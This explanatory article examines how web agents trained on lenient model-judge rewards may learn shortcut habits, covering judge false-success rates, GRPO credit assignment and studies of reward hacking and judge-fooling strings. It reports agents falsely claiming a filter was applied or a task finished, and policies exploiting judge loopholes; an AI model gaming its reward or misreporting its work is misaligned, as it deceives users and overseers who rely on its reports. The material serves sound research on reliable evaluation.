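# Shortcut Habits Learned by Web Agents Under Lenient Judge Rewards

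## How a web agent is trained on a model judge's verdict

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a browser by reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling, then reports back. A user might ask one to find the cheapest black leather sofa rated at least four stars, or to put a pair of clogs in a shopping cart. Many of these agents are vision-language models, which take in screenshots as well as text. Developers usually train them first to imitate recordings of successful attempts. Some then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes the actions from well-rewarded attempts more likely.

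Reinforcement learning needs some way to decide the reward. On a live shopping site, usually no program can check whether the agent found the right sofa, so developers give the record of the attempt to a second model, the judge, and use its verdict as the reward. If the judge is lenient, meaning that it often passes attempts that did not complete the task, training may strengthen whatever the agent did to get the pass. Four behaviours are natural candidates: stopping early, answering from the snippets on a search-results page, taking the first plausible item, and skipping the final or confirming step. The evidence that judging errors produce them is mostly indirect, and the plausibility of this explanation depends a good deal on the details of the training loop.

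### One attempt, from task to verdict

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, document such a training loop from end to end. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on live websites, which reached 67.0% success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 sites.

Each task consists of a starting address and an instruction in plain language. At every step the agent receives a screenshot, the page's address, some information about open tabs, and a short text message about what its last action did. It replies with reasoning and then one or more calls to a fixed set of 13 browser tools. Twelve operate the browser (click, hover, drag, type, press keys, scroll, wait, go to an address, go back, and open, switch or close a tab). The agent uses the thirteenth, done, to end the attempt and give its final answer.

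The judge will also read the text messages, which show whether the browser executed an action but not whether the action achieved anything. A click that opens nothing is still marked as a success, with a note that no navigation was visible. The done action produces a message that the task has been marked as done, regardless of the quality of the answer.

Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues gave the agent a warm start by training it to imitate example trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its pages, reasoning, actions and final answer. To produce the examples, a much larger model attempted each of about 15,600 tasks four times, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged which attempts had succeeded. The team kept 412 of the successes, choosing the shortest one for each task. A model's verdicts and a preference for short attempts had therefore already shaped the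 agent before it earned any reward.

Reinforcement learning then ran on about 2,200 tasks, with GPT-4.1 again as the default judge. The judge receives the instruction, the final answer, a history of the agent's tool calls with the browser's messages, and three recent screenshots. Attempts could last up to 15 steps in the first stage of training and 30 in the second, so in a long attempt the judge gets most pages only as text. Some pages are never captured in a screenshot, because the agent can chain several tool calls in one step and gets only one new screenshot at the end.

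The judge is prompted to treat screenshots as the strongest evidence and to trust them over the history when the two conflict. It may still accept information in the final answer that no screenshot shows, as long as that information is consistent with the screenshots and the history. It writes out its reasoning and then returns success or failure.

In one printed example, the judge correctly failed an attempt to find the closest dentist with a 5-star rating to zip code 98011. The agent searched for "dentist", ticked the 5-star filter, and answered with a dentist 0.2 miles away. But the site had set the search location to Quincy, Washington, and the agent never changed it, so the address in its answer had the zip code 98848. The judge identified the wrong location from the screenshots.

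A short program then turns the outcome into a number:

- The reward is −1 if the attempt ends because the agent repeatedly produced malformed output, such as tool calls that the browser cannot parse.
- It is 0 if the attempt otherwise breaks the required format.
- It is also 0, without any call to the judge, if the agent never reaches the done action or gives no answer with it. Reaching the step cap, the largest number of steps allowed in one attempt, falls under this rule, and so do browser errors and running out of context.
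- In every other case the reward is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A verdict that the program cannot read counts as 0.

If the judge times out or the infrastructure fails, training can drop the attempt. Under these rules, a wrong answer and running out of steps both earn 0, so an agent close to the step cap loses no reward by answering with whatever it has.

### Why a verifier is seldom available

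The alternative to a judge is a verifier, a program that checks the answer or the website's stored state directly. Writing one requires knowing the right answer in advance or having access to the site's database. Researchers have both when they host the website themselves, as in the WebArena benchmark, which checks outcomes with scripts. They rarely have either on somebody else's live site, because prices and listings change from week to week and nobody outside the company can look up whether an order went through. The lack of database access is most a problem for state-changing tasks, which alter something on the site, such as placing an order, posting a comment or changing a setting.

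Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *WebHarbor* that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in their experiments, and that changes to websites had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, another live benchmark, out of date. An answer key for such tasks would also go out of date as the websites changed. Many tasks also have no single correct string as an answer. *Weblica* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a model, GPT-4o, as judge. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human ones 88% of the time.

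Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a more hopeful view in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*. They argue that graphical interfaces often supply more objective evidence than free text does, such as the browser reaching a certain address, the page changing in a predictable way, or the database confirming a transaction. They also caution that such evidence may be incomplete or open to gaming. The main obstacle on the live web is that the trainer does not control the servers that hold the best of this evidence.

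One way around that is to rebuild the websites. *WebHarbor* made offline replicas of 153 of them, with task-specific verifiers, which took 57 contributors about five months. But it trained its own agent on OpenWebRL's GPT-4.1 reward instead of its own verifiers, to keep the comparison with OpenWebRL clean.

Among earlier systems, WebRL (2025) trained a text-only agent on self-hosted sites, with rewards from a judge model its developers had trained for the purpose. PAE, also from 2025, moved to the open web, prompted an existing model for the verdict, and had the agent imitate its own attempts that passed. *WebGym* (Bai and Taymanov, 2026) scaled this up to nearly 300,000 tasks and gave the judge a rubric for each one. The rubric breaks the task into separate facts, and the judge has to find evidence for every fact in the screenshots. A further check is whether the screenshots support each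 claim in the final answer. The reward is still 1 or 0 for the whole attempt, and failed attempts carry no weight in the update. OpenWebRL took its tasks from WebGym, but its judge prompt doesn't include the rubrics.

### From five verdicts to an update

The judge gives one verdict on a whole attempt, but training has to use it to change what the model does at each step. Hu and colleagues call this a severe credit-assignment problem, because the reward comes only at the end and doesn't show which steps earned it. OpenWebRL addresses this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task.

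Start from the policy, the agent's current tendency to choose each action in each situation. The agent attempts one task five times under the same policy. Because the model picks its actions with some randomness, and because live sites vary, the attempts come out differently. Say the five rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Their mean μ is 0.4 and their standard deviation σ, taken over the five, is about 0.49. The advantage of attempt *i* is its distance from the mean in units of that spread:

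A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

The two passed attempts get (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.22. The three failed ones get (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about −0.82. The real formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

How much a pass is worth therefore depends on how rare it is within its group:

| Passes among five attempts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
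| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |

Training then applies that number to every turn of the attempt. If a passed attempt had eight turns, a useful search, a pointless scroll and the final answer all receive +1.22, and the update makes each of them more likely in the situation where it occurred. In a failed attempt, every step becomes less likely, including the sensible ones. The objective gives no further credit for raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its old value or lowering it below 0.8 times, which keeps a single batch from moving the policy very far. Yang and colleagues also left out the division by attempt length used in an earlier version of the method, arguing that it would weaken the signal from long attempts at hard tasks.

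A pass-or-fail verdict is a blunt signal, but it works through repetition. The advantages in a group of five attempts add up to zero, so a behaviour that appears in all five gets pushed up and down by roughly equal amounts and stays about as likely as before. A behaviour that appears mostly in the passed attempts becomes more likely. Over the roughly 54,000 attempts that Yang and colleagues collected, the policy moves towards whatever separated the attempts the judge passed from the ones it failed.

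When all five attempts earn the same reward, the spread is zero and there is nothing to compare. *CLIFT* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of training on success and failure alone. OpenWebRL handles it with dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and keeps collecting until it has 48 mixed groups for the next round of updates. Yang and colleagues report that this removes groups in which the website failed or the task was trivial, and that training was less stable without it. A side effect is that the agent learns only from tasks on which the verdicts within a group differ.

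### False successes and shortcut habits

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can fail an attempt that succeeded (a false failure) or pass an attempt that failed (a false success).

*WebGym* includes a clear example of a false success. The task asked which food groups the Original Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the groups correctly but gave only general motives, such as identifying food sensitivities. The judge passed the attempt when it had only the task description, but failed it when given a rubric that listed the reasons as a separate item. A human evaluator also failed it. The missing reasons were easy to overlook because the answer did say something about why the diet eliminates foods.

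False successes are harder to find than false failures. Yang and colleagues read 100 failed attempts by hand and found a few that the judge had wrongly marked as incomplete, but this check could not find false successes, which are among the attempts the judge passed. Comparing a judge with a scripted verifier helps, though the team concedes that scripts may miss valid solutions. On the *WebHarbor* test set, the scripts passed 30.0% of the trained agent's attempts and a model-based judge passed 41.5%.

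False successes do harm mainly when they repeatedly reward the same behaviour. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case from robotics, in which a policy trained on a vision-language model's verdicts earned high reward without ever completing its assembly task. The cases of interest for web agents are milder. A shortcut habit here means a behaviour that becomes more frequent during training because the judge rewards it, even though it completes the task no more reliably.

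Each part of that definition excludes something, as the dentist task shows. Suppose a first agent leaves the location box alone because it never learned how to use the box. It lacks a skill, and would have failed the same way before training. Of the 100 failures that Yang and colleagues read, 13 came from errors of this kind, such as clicking the wrong element or missing a small dropdown. A second agent leaves the box alone because the site has already filled in 98011. This is a legitimate way to save effort, and training should encourage it. OpenWebRL reduces effort in a similar way by letting its agent click a search box, type and press Enter in a single step.

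Only the third agent has a shortcut habit. It can set the location, and early in training it often did. But suppose the judge regularly passed answers for the wrong town, perhaps because the listing looked right and the distance was short. Attempts that skipped the location box would then pass about as often as attempts that set it, and would run into a broken menu or the step cap less often. Over many groups of attempts, the agent would skip the box more and more.

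The first and third agents look identical in a single trajectory. To tell them apart, a researcher has to count how often the behaviour occurs at several points in training and check task completion without relying on the judge that assigns the reward.

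## How a judge's mistake turns into a habit

A shortcut becomes a habit only if the judge passes its bad results and the agent tries it often enough for training to reinforce it. Researchers know more about the judge's mistakes than about how often agents try shortcuts. Several groups have compared judge models' verdicts with human labels or scripted checks, and most found that the models passed many failed attempts.

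### Four kinds of judging error

The broadest error is agreement bias, a tendency to approve whatever the agent presents. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured it on about 1,300 recorded attempts at tasks from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena uses self-hosted websites, and many of its tasks depend on images. OSWorld uses desktop applications. The judges saw the screenshots and the agent's actions. The reference verdicts came from scripts that could read the stored state, after the team fixed bugs in some of them.

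For each attempt, Andrade and colleagues subtracted the script's reward from the judge's. This gives +1 for a false success, −1 for a false failure and 0 where the two agree, so a judge that leans neither way averages about zero. All 14 model configurations averaged above zero, from 0.08 for GPT-5 to 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Lite. The team also reported each judge's accuracy on successes and failures separately. GPT-4.1, which Yang and colleagues used as their default judge in training, had an overall accuracy of 74%, but it passed 36% of the failures as well as 90% of the true successes.

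Having the judges write out their reasoning did little to prevent the bias, because they often produced an argument for why a flawed attempt was fine. In one case the judge passed an answer that nothing in the trajectory supported. Restricting the judge to success or failure, with no label for partial success, made the bias worse, and one model's detection of failed web attempts dropped from 47% to 36%. The bias was also stronger when the agent was more capable than the judge. In reinforcement learning the agent improves while the judge usually stays the same, so an error rate measured before training may understate the rate at the end.

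Other errors come from what developers show the judge. A long attempt can produce more screenshots than a model reads reliably, and judge designs shorten the record in different ways. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two established judges. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge gets the final answer and up to 30 of the latest screenshots, but no full list of actions. WebJudge, from Online-Mind2Web, gets all the actions and at most five screenshots, picked for relevance, but no final answer. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a judge that selects training data gets only the first and last screenshots, along with the actions, the agent's reasoning and a text outline of the final page.

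In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the judge sees only three recent screenshots. A wrong date chosen early on may not appear in any of them, in which case the judge has to find it in the text of the action history.

Limiting the evidence a judge sees can also hurt the agent. *RMSWeb* (2026) re-examined every attempt failed by a judge that keeps only a limited number of screenshots, and found true successes among them. About 21% of these false failures came from the judge's faulty reasoning. In the rest, the evidence was in page text that the judge did not receive, or in screenshots that it overlooked or never saw. Missing evidence therefore doesn't always favour the agent, but it does when the judge fills the gap with the agent's own account.

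Judges often accept an agent's false claim of success. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a task to find the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. The judge could not see the page and repeated the claim. In another case, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but stated that it had succeeded, and the judge passed that too.

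Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verification method around this problem. They count files, database records and screenshots taken after an action as attested evidence. The agent's message that it has finished is only asserted evidence, which can suggest where to look but can't establish success on its own. They also note that an attempt can look successful even when the agent never saved its edits. A judge can miss this even if it sees every screenshot.

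The fourth error is to check only some of the task's conditions, as with the Whole30 question, where the judge overlooked the missing reasons. In an example from Lù and colleagues, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it. Andrade and colleagues describe a similar task, to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent added the first search result to the cart, and the judge passed the attempt although the agent had never sorted by price or checked out.

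People make this mistake as well. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge attempts on their own, then showed them a careful automatic verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task was done, nearly always from success to failure, after reading about something they had missed.

### How often judges pass failed work

Researchers usually report either precision, which is the share of the judge's passes that were real successes, or the false-success rate, which is the share of failed attempts that the judge passed.

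Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,302 trajectories from four agents and five benchmarks, with labels from six experts. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached 69.8% precision, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed had failed. Two experts who labelled the same subset agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. The labels may even have been generous. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts had called successful and, by their own stricter guidelines, considered 8 of them failures.

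Newer judge models still pass failed attempts. Sun and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash as a single-pass judge in October 2026 and found a precision of 79.3% on phone tasks, 68.2% on desktop tasks and 42.9% on scientific software. The judge passed a slightly smaller share of failed attempts on scientific software (24.8%) than on desktop tasks (27.9%), but its precision was lower because the agent failed more often. The reported rates imply that the agent succeeded on about 24% of the scientific tasks and 44% of the desktop ones. When more attempts fail, a larger share of the judge's passes are false.

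*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the chance of accepting wrong work as the chance that the work is wrong times the chance that the judge accepts it when it is wrong. Only the second factor describes the judge, and it can be high even when the judge's overall accuracy is high. The table gives this second factor for several judges, along with the share of true successes that each one passed.

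| Source and tasks | Judge | Failures passed | True successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrade and colleagues, web and desktop | GPT-4.1 | 36% | 90% |
| Same | GPT-5 | 22% | 86% |
| Rosset and colleagues, WebTailBench | WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 45% | 76% |
| Same | WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% |
| Rosset and colleagues, Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 60% | 88% |
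| Same | WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 82% |
| Sun and colleagues, phone | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 70% |
| Sun and colleagues, desktop | Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 75% |
| Sun and colleagues, scientific software | Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 60% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the tasks, agents and reference labels differ. In Rosset and colleagues' rows, though, a stronger model with the same judge prompt marked far fewer failures as successes but also rejected more real successes. They obtained much lower false-success rates, 1% and 8%, by redesigning the judge.

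Scripted checks tend to make the opposite mistake and reject successes. In Lù and colleagues' data, they had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the successes, often because the agent's answer was right but worded differently. A well-built script can do much better. In *OpenComputer* (2026), scripts agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 completed desktop tasks, while a model-based judge agreed on 95.

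Not all models are lenient, either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, reports that one model for checking maths answers accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The review treats this as an exception, since models generally tend to accept answers.

The pairings below match each kind of judge error with the habit it would reward, inferred from what the judge fails to check. Some of them overlap. For example, a judge that ignores the word "cheapest" would also reward an agent for taking the first plausible item.

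| Judging error | Habit it would pay for | How the pass comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | Stopping early | The agent announces that it has finished, and the judge goes along with it |
| Seeing only the last screenshots | Taking the first plausible item | The last page shows a suitable product, and the better ones were on pages outside the judge's view |
| Accepting claims that no screenshot can confirm | Answering from search snippets | The answer includes details that the agent never looked up on the page itself |
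| Checking some conditions but not all | Skipping the final or confirming step | The right item is in the cart, but the agent never placed the order |

### When haste earns more than care

Whether a false success rate of 20% or 30% is tolerable depends on how much reward the alternatives earn, even if true successes pass much more often. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a careful agent truly succeeds in 35% of its attempts, runs out of steps in 45%, and finishes with a wrong result in 20%. A hasty agent always finishes, but it truly succeeds in only 20% of attempts and ends wrongly in the other 80%. The judge passes 90% of true successes. Call the share of wrong endings that it passes *f*. Running out of steps earns 0 and never reaches the judge, as in Yang and colleagues' reward rule. The average rewards are then:

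- Careful: 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.20 × *f* = 0.315 + 0.20*f*
- Hasty: 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × *f* = 0.18 + 0.80*f*

If the judge never accepts a wrong ending (*f* = 0), the careful agent earns 0.315 and the hasty agent 0.18. The hasty agent has four times as many wrong endings, so its reward rises four times as fast as *f* grows. The two rewards are equal when 0.60*f* = 0.135, or *f* = 22.5%. Above that, the hasty agent earns more even though it completes fewer tasks. At 36%, the rate that Andrade and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1, the careful agent would earn 0.387 and the hasty agent 0.468.

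The threshold is a quarter of the rate at which true successes pass (0.225 is a quarter of 0.9). In this example, rushing earns more reward unless a true success is at least four times as likely to pass as a wrong ending. Judges that reject many real successes have a lower threshold, so rejecting good work makes the problem worse. In the table of measured rates, six of the nine rows are clearly above the threshold, GPT-5 is almost exactly at it, and two are below it: the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 on WebTailBench, and Gemini 3 Flash on phone tasks.

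That comparison is rough because the measured rates average over every kind of failure. The relevant rate is how often the judge passes failures caused by haste. Those may be easy to spot, such as an empty answer, or hard, such as a plausible product that isn't the cheapest.

The threshold also depends on the task and the step cap. If a longer cap let the careful agent turn half of its unfinished attempts into true successes, raising its success rate to 57.5%, rushing would earn more reward only if the judge passed more than about 56% of wrong endings. Shortcuts can raise reward the most on long tasks under a tight cap, where careful work often earns none.

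### Why one false success can count for so much

A false success has the largest effect on a hard task, because GRPO credits an attempt only for scoring above its group's average. If all five attempts at a task fail and the judge wrongly passes one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and that attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2.0. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.79.

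If the judge had passed four of the five attempts, each pass would have got only +0.50. A false success on a hard task therefore pushes the policy four times as hard as one on a task where most attempts pass. It also reduces the credit for a true success. If the judge passes one correct attempt and one wrong one, each gets +1.22, while the correct attempt would have got +2.0 if it were the only pass.

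Dynamic sampling adds to the effect. Without the false success, the group above would have scored five zeros, and training would have discarded it. Suppose a judge passes each wrong answer with an independent probability of 10%. If all five attempts at a task end with a wrong answer, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Training then keeps about two in five of these groups and reinforces a failure in each.

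If the judge mistakenly rewards wrong attempts at random, the next group of attempts may reinforce a different kind of failure, and the training updates largely cancel.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true reward + bias + noise

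The judge's reward has three parts: the true reward, which measures how well the agent did the task; a bias, which depends on features of the output that the judge favours for other reasons; and random noise. By one definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while the average true reward stays flat or falls.

Random judging errors slow training but still leave better behaviour with a higher average reward. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whatever the agent did, a behaviour that truly succeeds with probability *p* earns 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*, on average. Better behaviour therefore still earns more, though the difference is 40% smaller than it should be. A biased judge consistently gives extra reward to one kind of failure, and if that bonus is large enough, a behaviour that fails in this way earns more than one that succeeds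 more often.

This distinction is less clear for web agents, because only finished attempts reach the judge. With the same 20% random error in the invented example, the careful agent's average reward is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the hasty agent's is 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.32. The rewards are equal, although the careful agent completes far more tasks correctly. The judge's errors are random among the attempts it sees, but an attempt that runs out of steps can't pass by mistake, so the errors act as a steady bonus for finishing.

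If a judge's errors were mostly noise, asking it several times and taking the majority verdict should average them out. Andrade and colleagues tried this with eight verdicts per attempt. The share of failures that the judge caught went from 47% to 48% on the web tasks and from 63% to 62% on the desktop tasks. A single verdict on a failed web attempt was right slightly less than half the time, so a majority vote could do little to help there. Using different models also has limited benefit. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that together the models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

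Wang and colleagues also tested how a consistent judging error affects training. They scored a 4-billion-parameter language model's answers with an ordinary judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a certain format, blessing phrases and self-praise. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, which gave eight training runs with a known bias.

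In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising after a certain point while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. In the other two runs, the model did not pick up the rewarded feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that it was too rare in those settings for the model to find in time.

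The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began earlier where the rewarded feature had often appeared alongside genuinely good answers in the first 60 steps. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only six cases and the features also differed in other ways. If it carried over to web agents, they would learn absurd shortcuts later than plausible ones, such as opening the first search result, which is sometimes the right thing to do.

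### Predicting which loophole training will find

Wang and colleagues built the loopholes into their judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether one can predict, before training starts, which of a real judge's existing loopholes an agent will exploit first. A loophole matters only if the model happens to use it and the judge then rewards it, so they multiplied how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts that pattern when it is wrong. They call the product exposure.

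In a hypothetical training step with 256 answers, a pattern that makes up 4% of the answers and passes the judge 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards. A pattern that passes 95% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of the answers earns fewer than one. The judge passes the rarer pattern at a higher rate, but the common one earns more reward because it appears far more often.

The model being trained had 1.5 billion parameters and solved maths problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each of its answers with a reference answer. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of worthless response that earlier work had shown can fool judges, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each response on 471 problems.

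The starting model almost never produced these responses on its own. It did so in 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. The team therefore added them to a short round of imitation training, where each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three starting models so that every pattern had each dose once. Then they measured how often each model produced each pattern, recorded the exposure scores, and ran 300 steps of GRPO with the judge as the only reward. A separate checker, hidden from the model, tracked which answers were right. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

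A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6, and the pattern that the model produced most often came first in only 2. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. Of two related judges from the same starting models, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one was exploited in one. The more accurate judge was much easier to fool with the particular strings the model had learned to produce.

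Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers to hard problems and over 60% of answers to easy ones. Because GRPO scores each answer against its group, an accepted trick earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one, by the same calculation that gives the only accepted answer in a group +2.0. A trick also needs to be accepted more often than the model's other answers to the same problems to earn a positive advantage on average. On easy problems, most tricks were not accepted often enough.

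Lyu and colleagues then predicted the outcomes of ten further runs in advance. In four, they blocked one pattern with a rule and correctly predicted which pattern would win next in three. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, chosen so that exposure pointed to a different one than either acceptance rate or frequency did alone. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. Still, acceptance rate alone was a reasonable guide to whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time, compared with about 97% for exposure.

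These tasks do not resemble web browsing. The model writes one answer without opening a page, and the judge has a reference answer. There are no screenshots and no step cap. The tricks are strings that are always worthless, while a web shortcut is often a sensible action taken in the wrong place. The team also had to plant the patterns, and they warn that larger models may find others.

The same multiplication should apply to web agents, but the frequency factor looks less reassuring for them. Every attempt ends with a decision to stop, and a weak agent will often stop at the wrong moment without anyone planting the behaviour. Even a judge that passes such endings only occasionally could therefore give many false rewards.

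To apply the method to a web agent, one would count how often the starting agent takes each shortcut and how often the judge passes the resulting failures. Most published judge measurements, including the table above, pool all failures. Sun and colleagues come closer by separately testing attempts in which the agent falsely reported that it was done. Their verifier rejected about 80% of these reports, and the single-pass judge rejected fewer in every environment.

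## What training runs show when a second check is applied

A rising training reward can mean that the agent is completing more tasks, or only that it is getting better at passing the judge. Two projects used a second check that can help tell which. Yang and colleagues trained the same agent against different judges and scored the results with GPT-4.1. The *WebHarbor* team scored finished agents with scripts whose results did not affect training.

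### Replacing the judge

Yang and colleagues compared three judges in otherwise similar training runs: GPT-4.1; an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to copy GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts on about 12,500 attempts; and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, without any such tuning.

The runs judged by GPT-4.1 and by its copy followed nearly the same curves. With the untuned judge, training reward rose higher, but success on Online-Mind2Web was much lower. The team called this clear reward hacking but did not say what the agent had learned to do.

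They also tested the judges separately on 500 attempts from different stages of training, with GPT-4.1's verdicts as the reference. Precision here is the share of a judge's passes that GPT-4.1 also passed, and recall is the share of GPT-4.1's passes that the judge passed too. Yang and colleagues report these percentages:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of GPT-4.1, 8B | 89.8 | 89.5 | 94.8 |
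| Copy of GPT-4.1, 4B | 85.2 | 86.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, untuned | 85.8 | 87.4 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 80.6 | 78.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untuned | 76.8 | 75.7 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 83.6 | 93.4 |
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 95.2 | 61.7 |
| WebJudge-7B | 71.6 | 67.9 | 96.9 |

The untuned 8B judge and the 8B copy had similar recall, so they differed mainly in leniency. The table's figures imply that GPT-4.1 passed about 58% of the 500 attempts. From that, we can estimate that the untuned judge passed about 35% of the attempts GPT-4.1 failed, and the copy fewer than 20%. In the invented example of the careful and the hasty agent, rushing would benefit the agent if either judge passed more than about 23% of failed attempts. If GPT-4.1's verdicts are taken as correct, the untuned judge is above that threshold and the copy is below it.

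The untuned judge's leniency alone can explain part of the higher training reward. On the same 500 attempts, it would have passed about 68%, ten points more than GPT-4.1. The low success rate in evaluation is therefore more informative, although it could also have come from a judge so noisy that the agent learned little. The best evidence against that would be a gap between reward and success that kept widening during training, because a fixed amount of leniency adds a roughly constant amount to the reward.

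Even so, this is the cleanest evidence here that the choice of judge affects what an agent learns. The untuned judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on four attempts in five, which might have seemed good enough before training. The 500 attempts also can't show how the judge would do on attempts by an agent trained to satisfy it.

### Where GPT-4.1 checked its own work

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to label the 500 attempts and to score the evaluation curves. This gave a second check on the agent trained with the untuned judge, but not on the agent trained with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 regularly passed a certain kind of incomplete answer, an agent that learned to give such answers would score well in both training and evaluation. The copy would pass many of them too, since the team had trained it to agree with GPT-4.1.

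The comparison may exaggerate how much worse the untuned judge was, because the other two agents had an advantage with the examiner. It also can't show GPT-4.1's own leniency, which was considerable in Andrade and colleagues' tests.

The official benchmark scores are a partial check on these results because they come from other judge models. On Online-Mind2Web, with o4-mini as judge, the 4-billion-parameter agent went from 47.0% after the warm start to 67.0% after training with GPT-4.1. In the table above, o4-mini was far stricter than GPT-4.1, but the official benchmark uses a different prompt, so the strictness may not carry over. On DeepShop, a shopping benchmark scored by GPT-4o, the agent went from 48.7% to 64.0%. With gains this large under other judges, it is unlikely that the agent only learned GPT-4.1's quirks. But judge models tend to make the same mistakes, so o4-mini and GPT-4o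 may miss some of the same errors as GPT-4.1.

Yang and colleagues ran a rougher check on the copied judge by comparing it with human labels, using the expert-labelled trajectories that Lù and colleagues had collected. The judge's precision was 72.8% and its recall 72.5%. About 27% of the trajectories it passed were therefore failures by the experts' standard, compared with about 10% by GPT-4.1's standard. Some of that difference must come from the data, which involved different agents and lacked most of the browser messages that the judge had learned to use, and the team regards the result as a lower bound. It is unknown how much of the rest of the difference came from errors inherited from GPT-4.1.

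WebJudge-7B shows how much such figures depend on the attempts and the labels. It seemed very lenient when GPT-4.1 supplied the reference labels, with the lowest precision and highest recall of the eight judges. On the expert-labelled data, its precision was 75.7% and its recall only 58.0%, so it seemed fairly strict.

### When reward and success part without a change of judge

Reward and evaluation success can also diverge when the judge stays the same. Yang and colleagues report two such cases.

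One run replaced GRPO with filtered imitation, which PAE and *WebGym* also use and in which the agent learns only from its attempts that passed. The run started from the same warm-start model and at first earned competitive training rewards. But its evaluation success fell steadily and ended below 30%, while the GRPO run's rose above 50%.

A lenient judge could contribute to a decline like this, because filtered imitation copies false successes as well as true ones and, unlike GRPO, never uses failed attempts to teach the policy what to avoid. Filtered imitation also gives more weight to easy tasks, since they produce most of the passes, and this alone might make the agent worse at hard ones. The run also differed from the GRPO run in having no dynamic sampling and a fixed number of tasks per round. The team concluded only that imitating filtered attempts is not enough for reliable improvement,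 and did not blame the judge.

In the other case, which involved GRPO itself, the team raised the number of update rounds per batch of attempts from the usual two to three. Training reward stayed high, but evaluation success peaked early and later declined. The team attributes this to reusing attempts that no longer reflected what the current policy would do.

High reward with falling success does not prove that the agent has found a flaw in the judge. The agent may have become too specialised in its training tasks, which differ from the evaluation tasks, or training may have become unstable. The judge swap is stronger evidence than either of these runs because it included a comparison run with a better judge.

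### Reading the failures

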